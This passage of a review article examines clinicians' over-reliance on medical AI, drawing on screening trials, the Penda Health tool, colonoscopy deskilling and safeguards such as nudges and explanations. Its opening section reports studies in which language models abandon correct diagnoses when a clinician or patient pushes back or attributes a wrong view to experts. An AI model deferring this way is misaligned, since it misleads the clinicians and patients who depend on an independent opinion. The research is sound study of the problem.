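|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-80B without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

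When GPT-4o gives way to a clinician's argument, the clinician should remain almost exactly as unsure as before. GPT-5 with reasoning gave way about four times as often to a correct clinician as to a wrong one, so its agreement is some evidence that the clinician is right. But it also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments, so its refusal should lower the clinician's confidence only from 50% to 44%.

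The effect of giving reasons for a wrong diagnosis varies between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, abandoning the correct diagnosis in 42.9% of runs with reasons and 73.9% without. A clinician who has learnt how to get an independent second opinion from one model may therefore have to learn a different approach for another.

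The source of an opinion also affects how much it sways a model. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models all the findings in 1,035 cases, asked for a diagnosis, and then presented a wrong one as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training. Depending on the model, final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower when the opinion was attributed to clinicians than when it was attributed to neighbours. The two messages also differed in other wording. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.9% with the clinicians' opinion and 71.8% with the neighbours'. On medical exam cases, the accuracy gap between the two sources was larger for the four medical models (20 to 38 points) than for the three general ones (5 to 15 points).

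Some of this deference is defensible. *BASIL* (2025) notes that a user's stated belief can be evidence, and a clinician's opinion usually deserves more weight than a neighbour's. In another experiment by Fang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62% when one of five clinicians backed the correct diagnosis to 90% when four did. But even if a model weighs a clinician's opinion perfectly, its answer will already reflect that opinion. It may be the best answer for a colleague to act on, but the clinician who supplied the opinion still has to discount their own contribution before treating the rest as new information.

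Newer models still change their diagnoses readily when challenged. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), patients' messages disputed the model's diagnosis over three turns. When they insisted on an invented disease, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in only 2.8% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 24%. Across the models, most changes came at the first objection. A clinician who only expresses doubt could therefore get a different answer without giving the model any reason to change it.

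Asking a model for a diagnosis too early is another risk. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* that models tend to commit to a diagnosis prematurely when findings arrive in stages. Asking for the diagnosis later improved the accuracy of their first diagnosis by up to 62.6%. Clinicians who ask after every finding lose some of that improvement, and the early answers remain in the conversation.

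### How experienced and junior clinicians use an interactive tool

Experienced clinicians may question a model more actively than junior ones. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, asked 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics to each judge the risk for ten past patients, five with a system called AICare and five without. AICare plots the patient's predicted risk over successive visits, lists the test results that contributed most, and adds a summary written by a language model. Users can inspect the prediction but cannot change it by disputing it.

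Zhu and colleagues had usable screen recordings for nine senior clinicians, with more than five years' experience, and three junior ones. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors and compared past trends with current results about four times as often. The researchers call this "adversarial verification", meaning that the seniors tested the model's logic against the data. They think the juniors used the system as a scaffold, starting from the risk curve and organising their own analysis around it. Juniors averaged 75 seconds per case with AICare and 111 without it, while seniors averaged 132 with it and 114 without, but chance could explain both differences.

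Three juniors are too few to generalize from, and a recording of cursor movements doesn't reveal the reasons for them. A senior clinician who inspects a dip in the curve may be looking for a flaw or for support. The accuracy figures are also inconclusive. At the one hospital with enough data to compare, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five seniors and fell from 73% to 60% among three juniors, but neither change was statistically significant.

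Experience may affect reliance differently when the clinician can steer the model. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, the more experienced GPs often discussed a plan with the patient before opening the calculator, and trusted their own judgement if the result differed from it. This habit limits the calculator's influence, but a clinician who types a firm view into a language model may get it back with added reasons. Nobody seems to have tested whether experienced clinicians steer language models more than juniors do.

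### Changes over many cases

Influence can also build up from one patient to the next. In the first QCancer vignette study, the GPs' initial estimates moved slightly closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the cases. Most of the change appeared after the break between sessions, which Kostopoulou and colleagues interpret as learning that had time to consolidate. Several GPs also said they had learnt how much particular symptoms contribute to the risk.

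The GPs gave these estimates before seeing each patient's score, so they weren't simply copying it. This suggests they were learning from the algorithm rather than depending on it. However, the researchers measured how close the GPs' estimates were to the algorithm's, and the patients were invented, so there were no outcomes to check either estimate against. The GPs had also overestimated the risk in most cases, so they could have moved closer to QCancer by lowering all their estimates a little, without understanding symptoms any better.

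Even when a GP learns from QCancer, the calculator becomes less useful as a second opinion. A GP who has absorbed its way of weighing symptoms will agree with it more often, but that agreement will be weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the GP may now underrate the same symptoms the algorithm does. To distinguish learning from dependence, researchers would have to remove the calculator after months of use and compare the GPs' unaided estimates with what happened to their patients. GPs who had learnt would be more accurate than before they started using it, and those who had become dependent would be less accurate.

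GPs also influence calculators over time, because developers build many of them from GP records. In their analysis of the actors' consultations, Kostopoulou and colleagues warn that selective notes can make symptoms look more predictive than they are. A calculator trained on such notes would overestimate the risk for patients whose GPs record every symptom. Similarly, a calculator trained on tests that clinicians ordered on suspicion overestimates the risk for patients tested routinely.

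## Whether experimental results hold in real screening programmes

Most of the clinicians described so far were judging past or invented cases, so their answers affected no patients. Several screening programmes have since reported results from radiologists using AI in their daily work, and these are much better than the experiments would suggest. This is partly because an experiment can measure how often a reader accepts a particular wrong answer, whereas a programme mostly counts the cancers it finds and the healthy people it recalls.

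### How a reader study differs from a working day

Disease is far more common in reader studies than in screening clinics. In the English eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 20 mammograms the software left unmarked showed a cancer. In the German programme described below, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 5,800 of the mammograms the software rated as normal. Readers at work have much better reason to relax over an unmarked image, so they probably relax more than readers did in the experiments.

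Reader studies may distort responses to flags in the opposite direction, exaggerating commission errors. About two thirds of the flags in that experiment were right, compared with one in ten in the screening example at the start. Radiologists who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms will presumably be slower to follow the next one. Readers also become more suspicious of every image when disease is more common, so they find more cancers unaided than they would at work. Misleading software can therefore make them miss more cancers that they would otherwise have found.

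Frequent planted errors may make participants in experiments warier of the tool, while having no real patients may make them check it less carefully. But they have no reason to fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer, and at work that fear makes it hard for clinicians to dismiss a flag. Being watched probably reduces reliance, since people tend to take more care when a researcher is recording them, and that care is likely to fade over months of routine use. These effects partly cancel out, and nobody seems to have measured them together, so researchers can't simply scale a laboratory result up or down to predict reliance in a clinic.

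### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the first widely used software for reading mammograms, performed less well in practice than early tests had suggested. The software marked suspicious spots, and in those tests it marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first product in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon paid extra for its use, and by 2008 radiologists were using CAD on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

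*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, with no clear gain in sensitivity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) examined more than 600,000 newer, digital mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms each way, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it.

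That last result is what one would expect if radiologists had come to trust the absence of a mark. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Current systems were trained on large image collections and are more accurate than CAD was, so they needed their own trials.

### The Swedish randomised trial

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and sorted the mammograms by risk. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, because of this sorting, about 90% were read by one radiologist instead of two. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that their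 reading workload was 44% lower.

A higher detection rate can hide omission errors, so a better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram that the programme had cleared. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

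The 12% difference could easily be due to chance. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported reading led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met its aim. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity, here the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it.

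That rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two thirds of it comes from the extra detections and would have appeared even if interval cancers had not fallen. Radiologists with AI found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about two per 10,000. The other 12 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

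*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper from July 2026, takes a favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that the gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, not in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and more often stay harmless. This makes large-scale overdiagnosis less likely, but the trial did not directly measure overdiagnosis, or measure deaths from breast cancer.

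Denmark's programme has reported similar gains. After it introduced AI, the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

### What German radiologists did with the alerts

MASAI's main results show how many cancers radiologists found with AI, but not what they did when they disagreed with it. PRAIM, a German study, recorded some of this. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed mammograms from 461,818 women at 12 sites. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.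 For each mammogram, the 119 radiologists could choose between ordinary software and a viewer with AI made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

The viewer gave advice in both of the orders compared earlier. It tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal before the radiologist opened them (model-first). For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had judged the mammogram (clinician-first), and then showed an alert and the suspicious region only if the radiologist had called it normal. Eisemann and colleagues call this second feature the safety net and expected it to limit automation bias. They acknowledge that the normal tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls.

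The safety net contradicted a radiologist in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They changed their minds far more often than the veterinary radiologists who did so in only 5% of their disagreements with an AI, perhaps because each alert concerned a single possible cancer and accepting it only meant a discussion with colleagues. The second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers, although Eisemann and colleagues hold that they would have been missed without the safety net.

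In the other 1,156 examinations, the radiologist rejected the alert. These women had no further tests, so nobody yet knew how many had cancer. Radiologists would have rejected about 58 correct alerts if one in 20 of the women had cancer, but if almost none did, they spared more than a thousand women a needless discussion of their mammogram, and some of them a recall. Eisemann and colleagues planned to find out through two to three years of follow-up.

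Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These figures depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 compared with 38.4), and the difference in detection was smaller (6.4 compared with 6.0). Adjustment was necessary because some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged as normal but switched to their usual software, which had better tools, for difficult ones. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in this study than in MASAI.

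### Cancers behind a normal tag

Vara's software rated every mammogram, including those that radiologists read without the AI viewer. For mammograms the software rated normal, radiologists' decisions can therefore be compared between readings with and without the viewer. The rates in the table are calculated from the study's counts.

| Mammograms that the AI rated normal | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
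|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Among examinations that the AI tagged as normal, German radiologists who used the AI viewer found cancers at a little over half the rate of those who didn't. In the eye-tracking experiment, the English readers' detection rate fell by a similar proportion for cancers that their software missed. The match may be a coincidence, because the German study had so few of these cancers that its difference is borderline statistically significant.

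Radiologists using the viewer sent as many of these mammograms for discussion as the others did and recalled slightly more women, which would be surprising if they had stopped looking. They also chose which mammograms to read in the viewer, often after seeing the tag in their worklist, so the two groups of women may have differed. In many of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two radiologists used the viewer. The unaided colleague may have caught some of what the other missed, which would make any omission errors look rarer than they were.

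Reading times are consistent with either explanation. The median was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert, but normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway.

Even if omission errors caused the whole difference, they led radiologists to miss few cancers. At the rate achieved without the viewer, radiologists would have found 36 cancers in the mammograms tagged normal instead of 20. The 16 missed cancers compare with 204 found after alerts. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, with 15% fewer recalls. This supports the idea of leaving some cases to AI.

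### Cancer prompts in general practice

Field results from general practice are less encouraging, usually because GPs make little use of the tools. Software available to 439 English practices in 2013 calculated the risk of five groups of cancers from patients' records. It displayed a prompt during the consultation if the risk reached 2%, and the GP could open a symptom checker to add findings and recalculate the risk. Moffat, Ironmonger and Green evaluated the software for the Department of Health in *Clinical Decision Support Tool for Cancer (CDS) Project* (2014).

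GPs who filled in an optional form after using the symptom checker said that its risk estimate matched their own impression in 54% of cases, was higher in 31% and lower in 15%. In 19% of cases, they said they would not have referred or investigated the patient without it (33% for lung cancer and 9% for cancers of the gullet, stomach and pancreas). Referral records showed no strong evidence that urgent referrals had risen, perhaps because GPs used the tool on few patients or because it mainly prompted them to order tests. The GPs who answered were volunteers and had already seen the score when they described their own impression, so the 54% may overstate their agreement with it.

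The software calculated two scores for each patient, one from QCancer and one from a rival set of tools developed by Willie Hamilton, but showed each GP only one. The correlation between the two scores was 0.25, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. A GP who closely followed the displayed score would often have judged the same patient differently in a practice that used the other algorithm. One would need to know which score was worth relying on before asking whether GPs give it enough weight.

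A much larger test of the Hamilton tools, the ERICA trial, should show whether prompts lead to earlier diagnosis. ISRCTN's *Electronic Risk Assessment for Cancer for Patients in General Practice* (2019), the trial's registration, describes a plan to randomise 530 English practices and compare the share of cancers diagnosed at an early stage. Skyline's *ERICA Study Powerpoint* puts the number taking part at 477 and says the researchers hoped for an increase of 4% to 5%. The trial has finished, but its results do not seem to be out. In October 2026, Abel's *Cancer diagnosis and detection theme blog* (2026) reviewed the work of the Exeter group that runs the trial and mentioned no results.

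Interviews with 18 GPs in the trial give a reason to expect a modest effect. According to *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools*, GPs found many prompts redundant because the software works from symptoms they had coded themselves, and they tended to code a symptom only when they already thought it mattered. One said of coding diarrhoea, "There's no way on God's earth we are coding that regularly". The tool would then give the fewest prompts for patients the GP had not worried about, for whom a warning would help most.

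None of the quotations in *ERICA Interview Schedule*, the study's appendix, describes a cancer that a GP caught only because of a prompt. GPs can still feel uneasy about working without prompts, even when they ignore nearly all of them. One GP had started to switch off repeated alerts for particular patients but stopped for fear of missing something later, and said, "so I must have trusted it in some way".

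### A model that runs several times in one visit

The closest field test of repeated consultation was at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years' training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the notes to a language model each time the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history, the tests or the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with about half of the clinicians using the tool. OpenAI funded the study and supplied the model, GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

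Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the model's checks right. It first intended to run the model when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of the section the clinician was still writing, which could produce a string of pointless pop-ups.

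Physicians later reviewed a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer history-taking errors among clinicians who had it. In a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

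Clinicians did not defer to the model at first. Penda also ran it for the comparison group without showing those clinicians the results, and counted how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did only slightly better than those who couldn't. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, judged them generally sound, and began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues. Unresolved alerts then fell substantially. This probably helped patients while the alerts were right, but the ranking rewards clinicians for resolving alerts whether or not the alerts are right.

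Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested an almost identical tool in a randomised trial, without extra incentives to use it. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the tool.

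An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4%. This is good evidence that busy clinicians give sound advice too little weight. It doesn't show that they are safe from bad advice, because the panel reviewed only red alerts, and a wrong diagnosis that gets a green tick doesn't produce one.

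### Performance without the AI after regular use

Clinicians who use a model every day may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software that highlights possible growths during the examination helps doctors find adenomas, which can turn into bowel cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one trial in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another in which the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

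Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* objects that the study was not randomised and covered short periods in one country, so a general trend, the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. A comparison with centres that had not yet introduced AI would have controlled for trends and seasons much better.

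If the drop is real, endoscopists may have lost the ability to recognise adenomas, in which case they need retraining. Or they may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight them, in which case they might recover within days of switching it off. A change of habit is perhaps more likely, because three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, but the study can't show which happened.

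Whether patients lose out overall depends on how often doctors use the software. If AI raises detection by 14 percentage points when doctors use it and lowers it by six when they don't, overall detection improves as long as they use it in more than about 30% of examinations. With the smaller gain of nine points, they would have to use it in more than about 40%. These figures combine studies from different countries, so they are only a rough guide. For a hospital that uses AI for nearly every patient, lower detection during an outage is a greater concern than lower detection on average.

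Regular use may also teach clinicians to avoid errors. At Penda, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, and Korom and colleagues think clinicians had learnt to avoid the errors that triggered red responses. But Penda was still adjusting the alerts during the first month, which may have contributed to the fall, and clinicians may have learnt to write records in a way that avoided red responses. As with QCancer, only a period without the tool would show whether they had become better clinicians.

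### What a programme's totals can hide

Suppose two programmes each screen 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, and use the same AI, which flags 68 of the 80. In the first, radiologists keep searching unmarked images but dismiss some correct flags. In the second, they accept nearly every correct flag but have stopped searching unmarked images.

| | Cancers | First programme finds | Second programme finds |
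|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags them | 68 | 60 | 64 |
| AI does not flag them | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 64 | 64 |

The first programme has a fair amount of automation neglect and the second has severe automation bias, yet both report 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If the missed cancers all surface before the next screening, both also have 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000. These figures almost exactly match MASAI's results with AI. A programme could have both problems at once and still do better than it did without AI.

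Good overall results rule out a large net loss of detected cancers, but not a small one. If AI had made Swedish radiologists miss far more cancers than it helped them find, interval cancers would have risen noticeably. In the earlier screening example, deference led to two missed cancers per 10,000 women, while the upper limit of MASAI's confidence interval allows for about three more interval cancers per 10,000. Double reading also hides individual lapses, because a second radiologist may find what the first missed. Results can also improve without radiologists relying on the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists never saw the AI's results while reading. The AI sent high-scoring mammograms to the consensus conference, and this worked better than conventional reading.

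Totals can also lag behind a change in the model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when NHS screening services ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases, without letting it affect care, its developers had to reset its thresholds because the new data differed from the old. Clinicians are unlikely to notice such a problem. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial sepsis-prediction model before independent researchers tested it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in those tests the model missed two thirds of cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

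To measure over-reliance in a working programme, researchers need to know what the AI would have shown to clinicians who worked without it. They can then take the cancers the AI failed to flag and compare how many each group found. PRAIM and the Penda study both recorded the AI's hidden output for their comparison groups, but PRAIM had only 45 such cancers among more than a quarter of a million mammograms rated normal. That count leaves out the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, which researchers can add only after years of follow-up.

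## Which safeguards reduce over-trust

A safeguard against automation bias should make clinicians less likely to follow a model's wrong advice without making them ignore its correct advice. Many safeguards only change how often clinicians agree with the model. If the model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and clinicians become 10 percentage points less likely to follow its advice whether it is right or wrong, they reject nine more correct answers and one more wrong answer.

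*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured separately how often participants followed right advice and overrode wrong advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. As the display became richer, they followed more of the right advice (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4%, down from 43.8%). They had become more inclined to agree with the AI, and no better at recognising its mistakes. Their overall accuracy still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because the AI was usually right. At those rates, the richer display would lower accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a safeguard has reduced over-trust.

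According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), designers have tried two approaches: making users weigh the evidence themselves and helping them judge how reliable the system is.

### A traffic light beside the advice

A nudge changes how people see a choice without restricting it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a red, orange or green signal beside each recommendation.

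According to the trial's registration, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the signal's colour. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Even the green signal came with a safety warning.

Physicians who had the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered scores by about 14 points, so the nudge may recover roughly half of that loss. This comparison is only approximate because the trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

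The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show how the nudge affected scores when ChatGPT was right. If the nudge raised scores by 18 points on the flawed cases and lowered them by 3 on the sound ones, the average gain would be 7.5 points, close to the trial's result. But with those effects, the nudge would lower scores overall if ChatGPT were wrong in fewer than one case in seven.

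Some loss is plausible because the signal can turn red even when the advice is probably right. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average confidence of 85% would turn the signal red, but if the confidence ratings were accurate, that advice would still be right 85% of the time. Physicians who treated red as "wrong" would reject a lot of good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also found cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system err, even though it was performing within the expected range.

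It is also unclear how well the signal would detect real mistakes, because the researchers wrote the errors, and planted errors may be easier for other language models to detect than ones they would make too. If all three models share a misconception, the signal will be green when the physician most needs a warning. The trial also can't show whether the accuracy figure or the colours helped, because one group received both.

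### Explanations and citations

An explanation should let a clinician see when a model has reached its answer for a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

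In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which an attentive clinician could have recognized as irrelevant to pneumonia. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided level of 73.0%.

| | Without heat map | With heat map |
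|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did no harm when the model was sound, but they did little to protect clinicians from the biased one. The 2.3-point improvement could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). A heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the model, but the clinician has to work out why, which is hard to do in a few seconds. Newer evidence is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to only 88.5% when they also saw which areas had influenced the AI.

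Language models can explain their advice in words, which may be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw GPT-4's advice in different formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

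| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first on list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover diagnoses with sound explanations and diagnoses with faulty ones. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses more often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The reasoning seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept correct answers. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its answers more accurate, which could account for much of the 7.2-point gain. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for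 GPT-4's accuracy, but it was not significant in cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

The ranked list did worst. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop considering others. The list that helped GPs in the English timing trial was unranked, and they saw it before asking any questions.

Another 2026 study supports giving no explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that primary care clinicians diagnosing skin disease did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations from a language model improved their accuracy the least. Incorrect AI advice did not mislead the clinicians, but lay participants trusted the language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong.

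Citations give clinicians something more concrete to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answers, rated whether each source supported them, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how their willingness to switch depended on those ratings.

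| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Trusting answers that have a supporting source is sensible. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But doing so offers little protection when a source appears to support a wrong answer. Most physicians in that situation gave up a correct answer even though they had looked at the evidence, as safety advice usually recommends. The study doesn't prove that the citations persuaded them, because a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the source more generously.

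*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 13 of which measured how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Explanations seem largely to make the model's answer more persuasive, which helps when the answer is right.

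### Training in AI literacy

Training should teach clinicians what kinds of mistakes models make and how to check for them. Physicians in the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken an AI course beforehand, but planted errors still lowered their scores.

The studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed offer little support for educating clinicians about AI as a safeguard. In one, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it. Of two others that examined whether clinicians who knew more about AI made better decisions with it, one found no effect and the other found a harmful effect. In another, telling clinicians how well the AI performed made them trust it more. This result also matters for the nudge, since seeing an accuracy figure of 90% may reassure a sceptical physician as easily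 as it makes a trusting one more cautious.

Feedback on their own decisions may help clinicians more than general knowledge. A radiologist who learnt that 40 of their last 50 overrides were mistakes would have reason to override less, and one who learnt that they had accepted several false alarms in a row would have reason to look harder. None of the reviewed studies gave clinicians such feedback. In screening it arrives slowly, because a missed cancer may take two years to appear. A programme could instead test its readers on old mammograms with known outcomes.

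Nobody seems to have measured how much of the benefit of AI advice is lost through training. A course that dwells on AI's failures could make clinicians reject more good advice. Measuring this would require a trial that includes both right and wrong advice and an untrained group.

### Making the clinician answer first

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for a step that makes people think before they see or accept an answer. In decision support, this usually means clinicians must record their own judgement before the software shows its own. The dermatology study supports this approach. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, particularly when it came with a language model's explanation.

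The drawback is that clinicians who have already committed to an assessment may not reconsider it, as happened with the veterinary radiologists. In Jackson and colleagues' review, the only study that examined order found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment.

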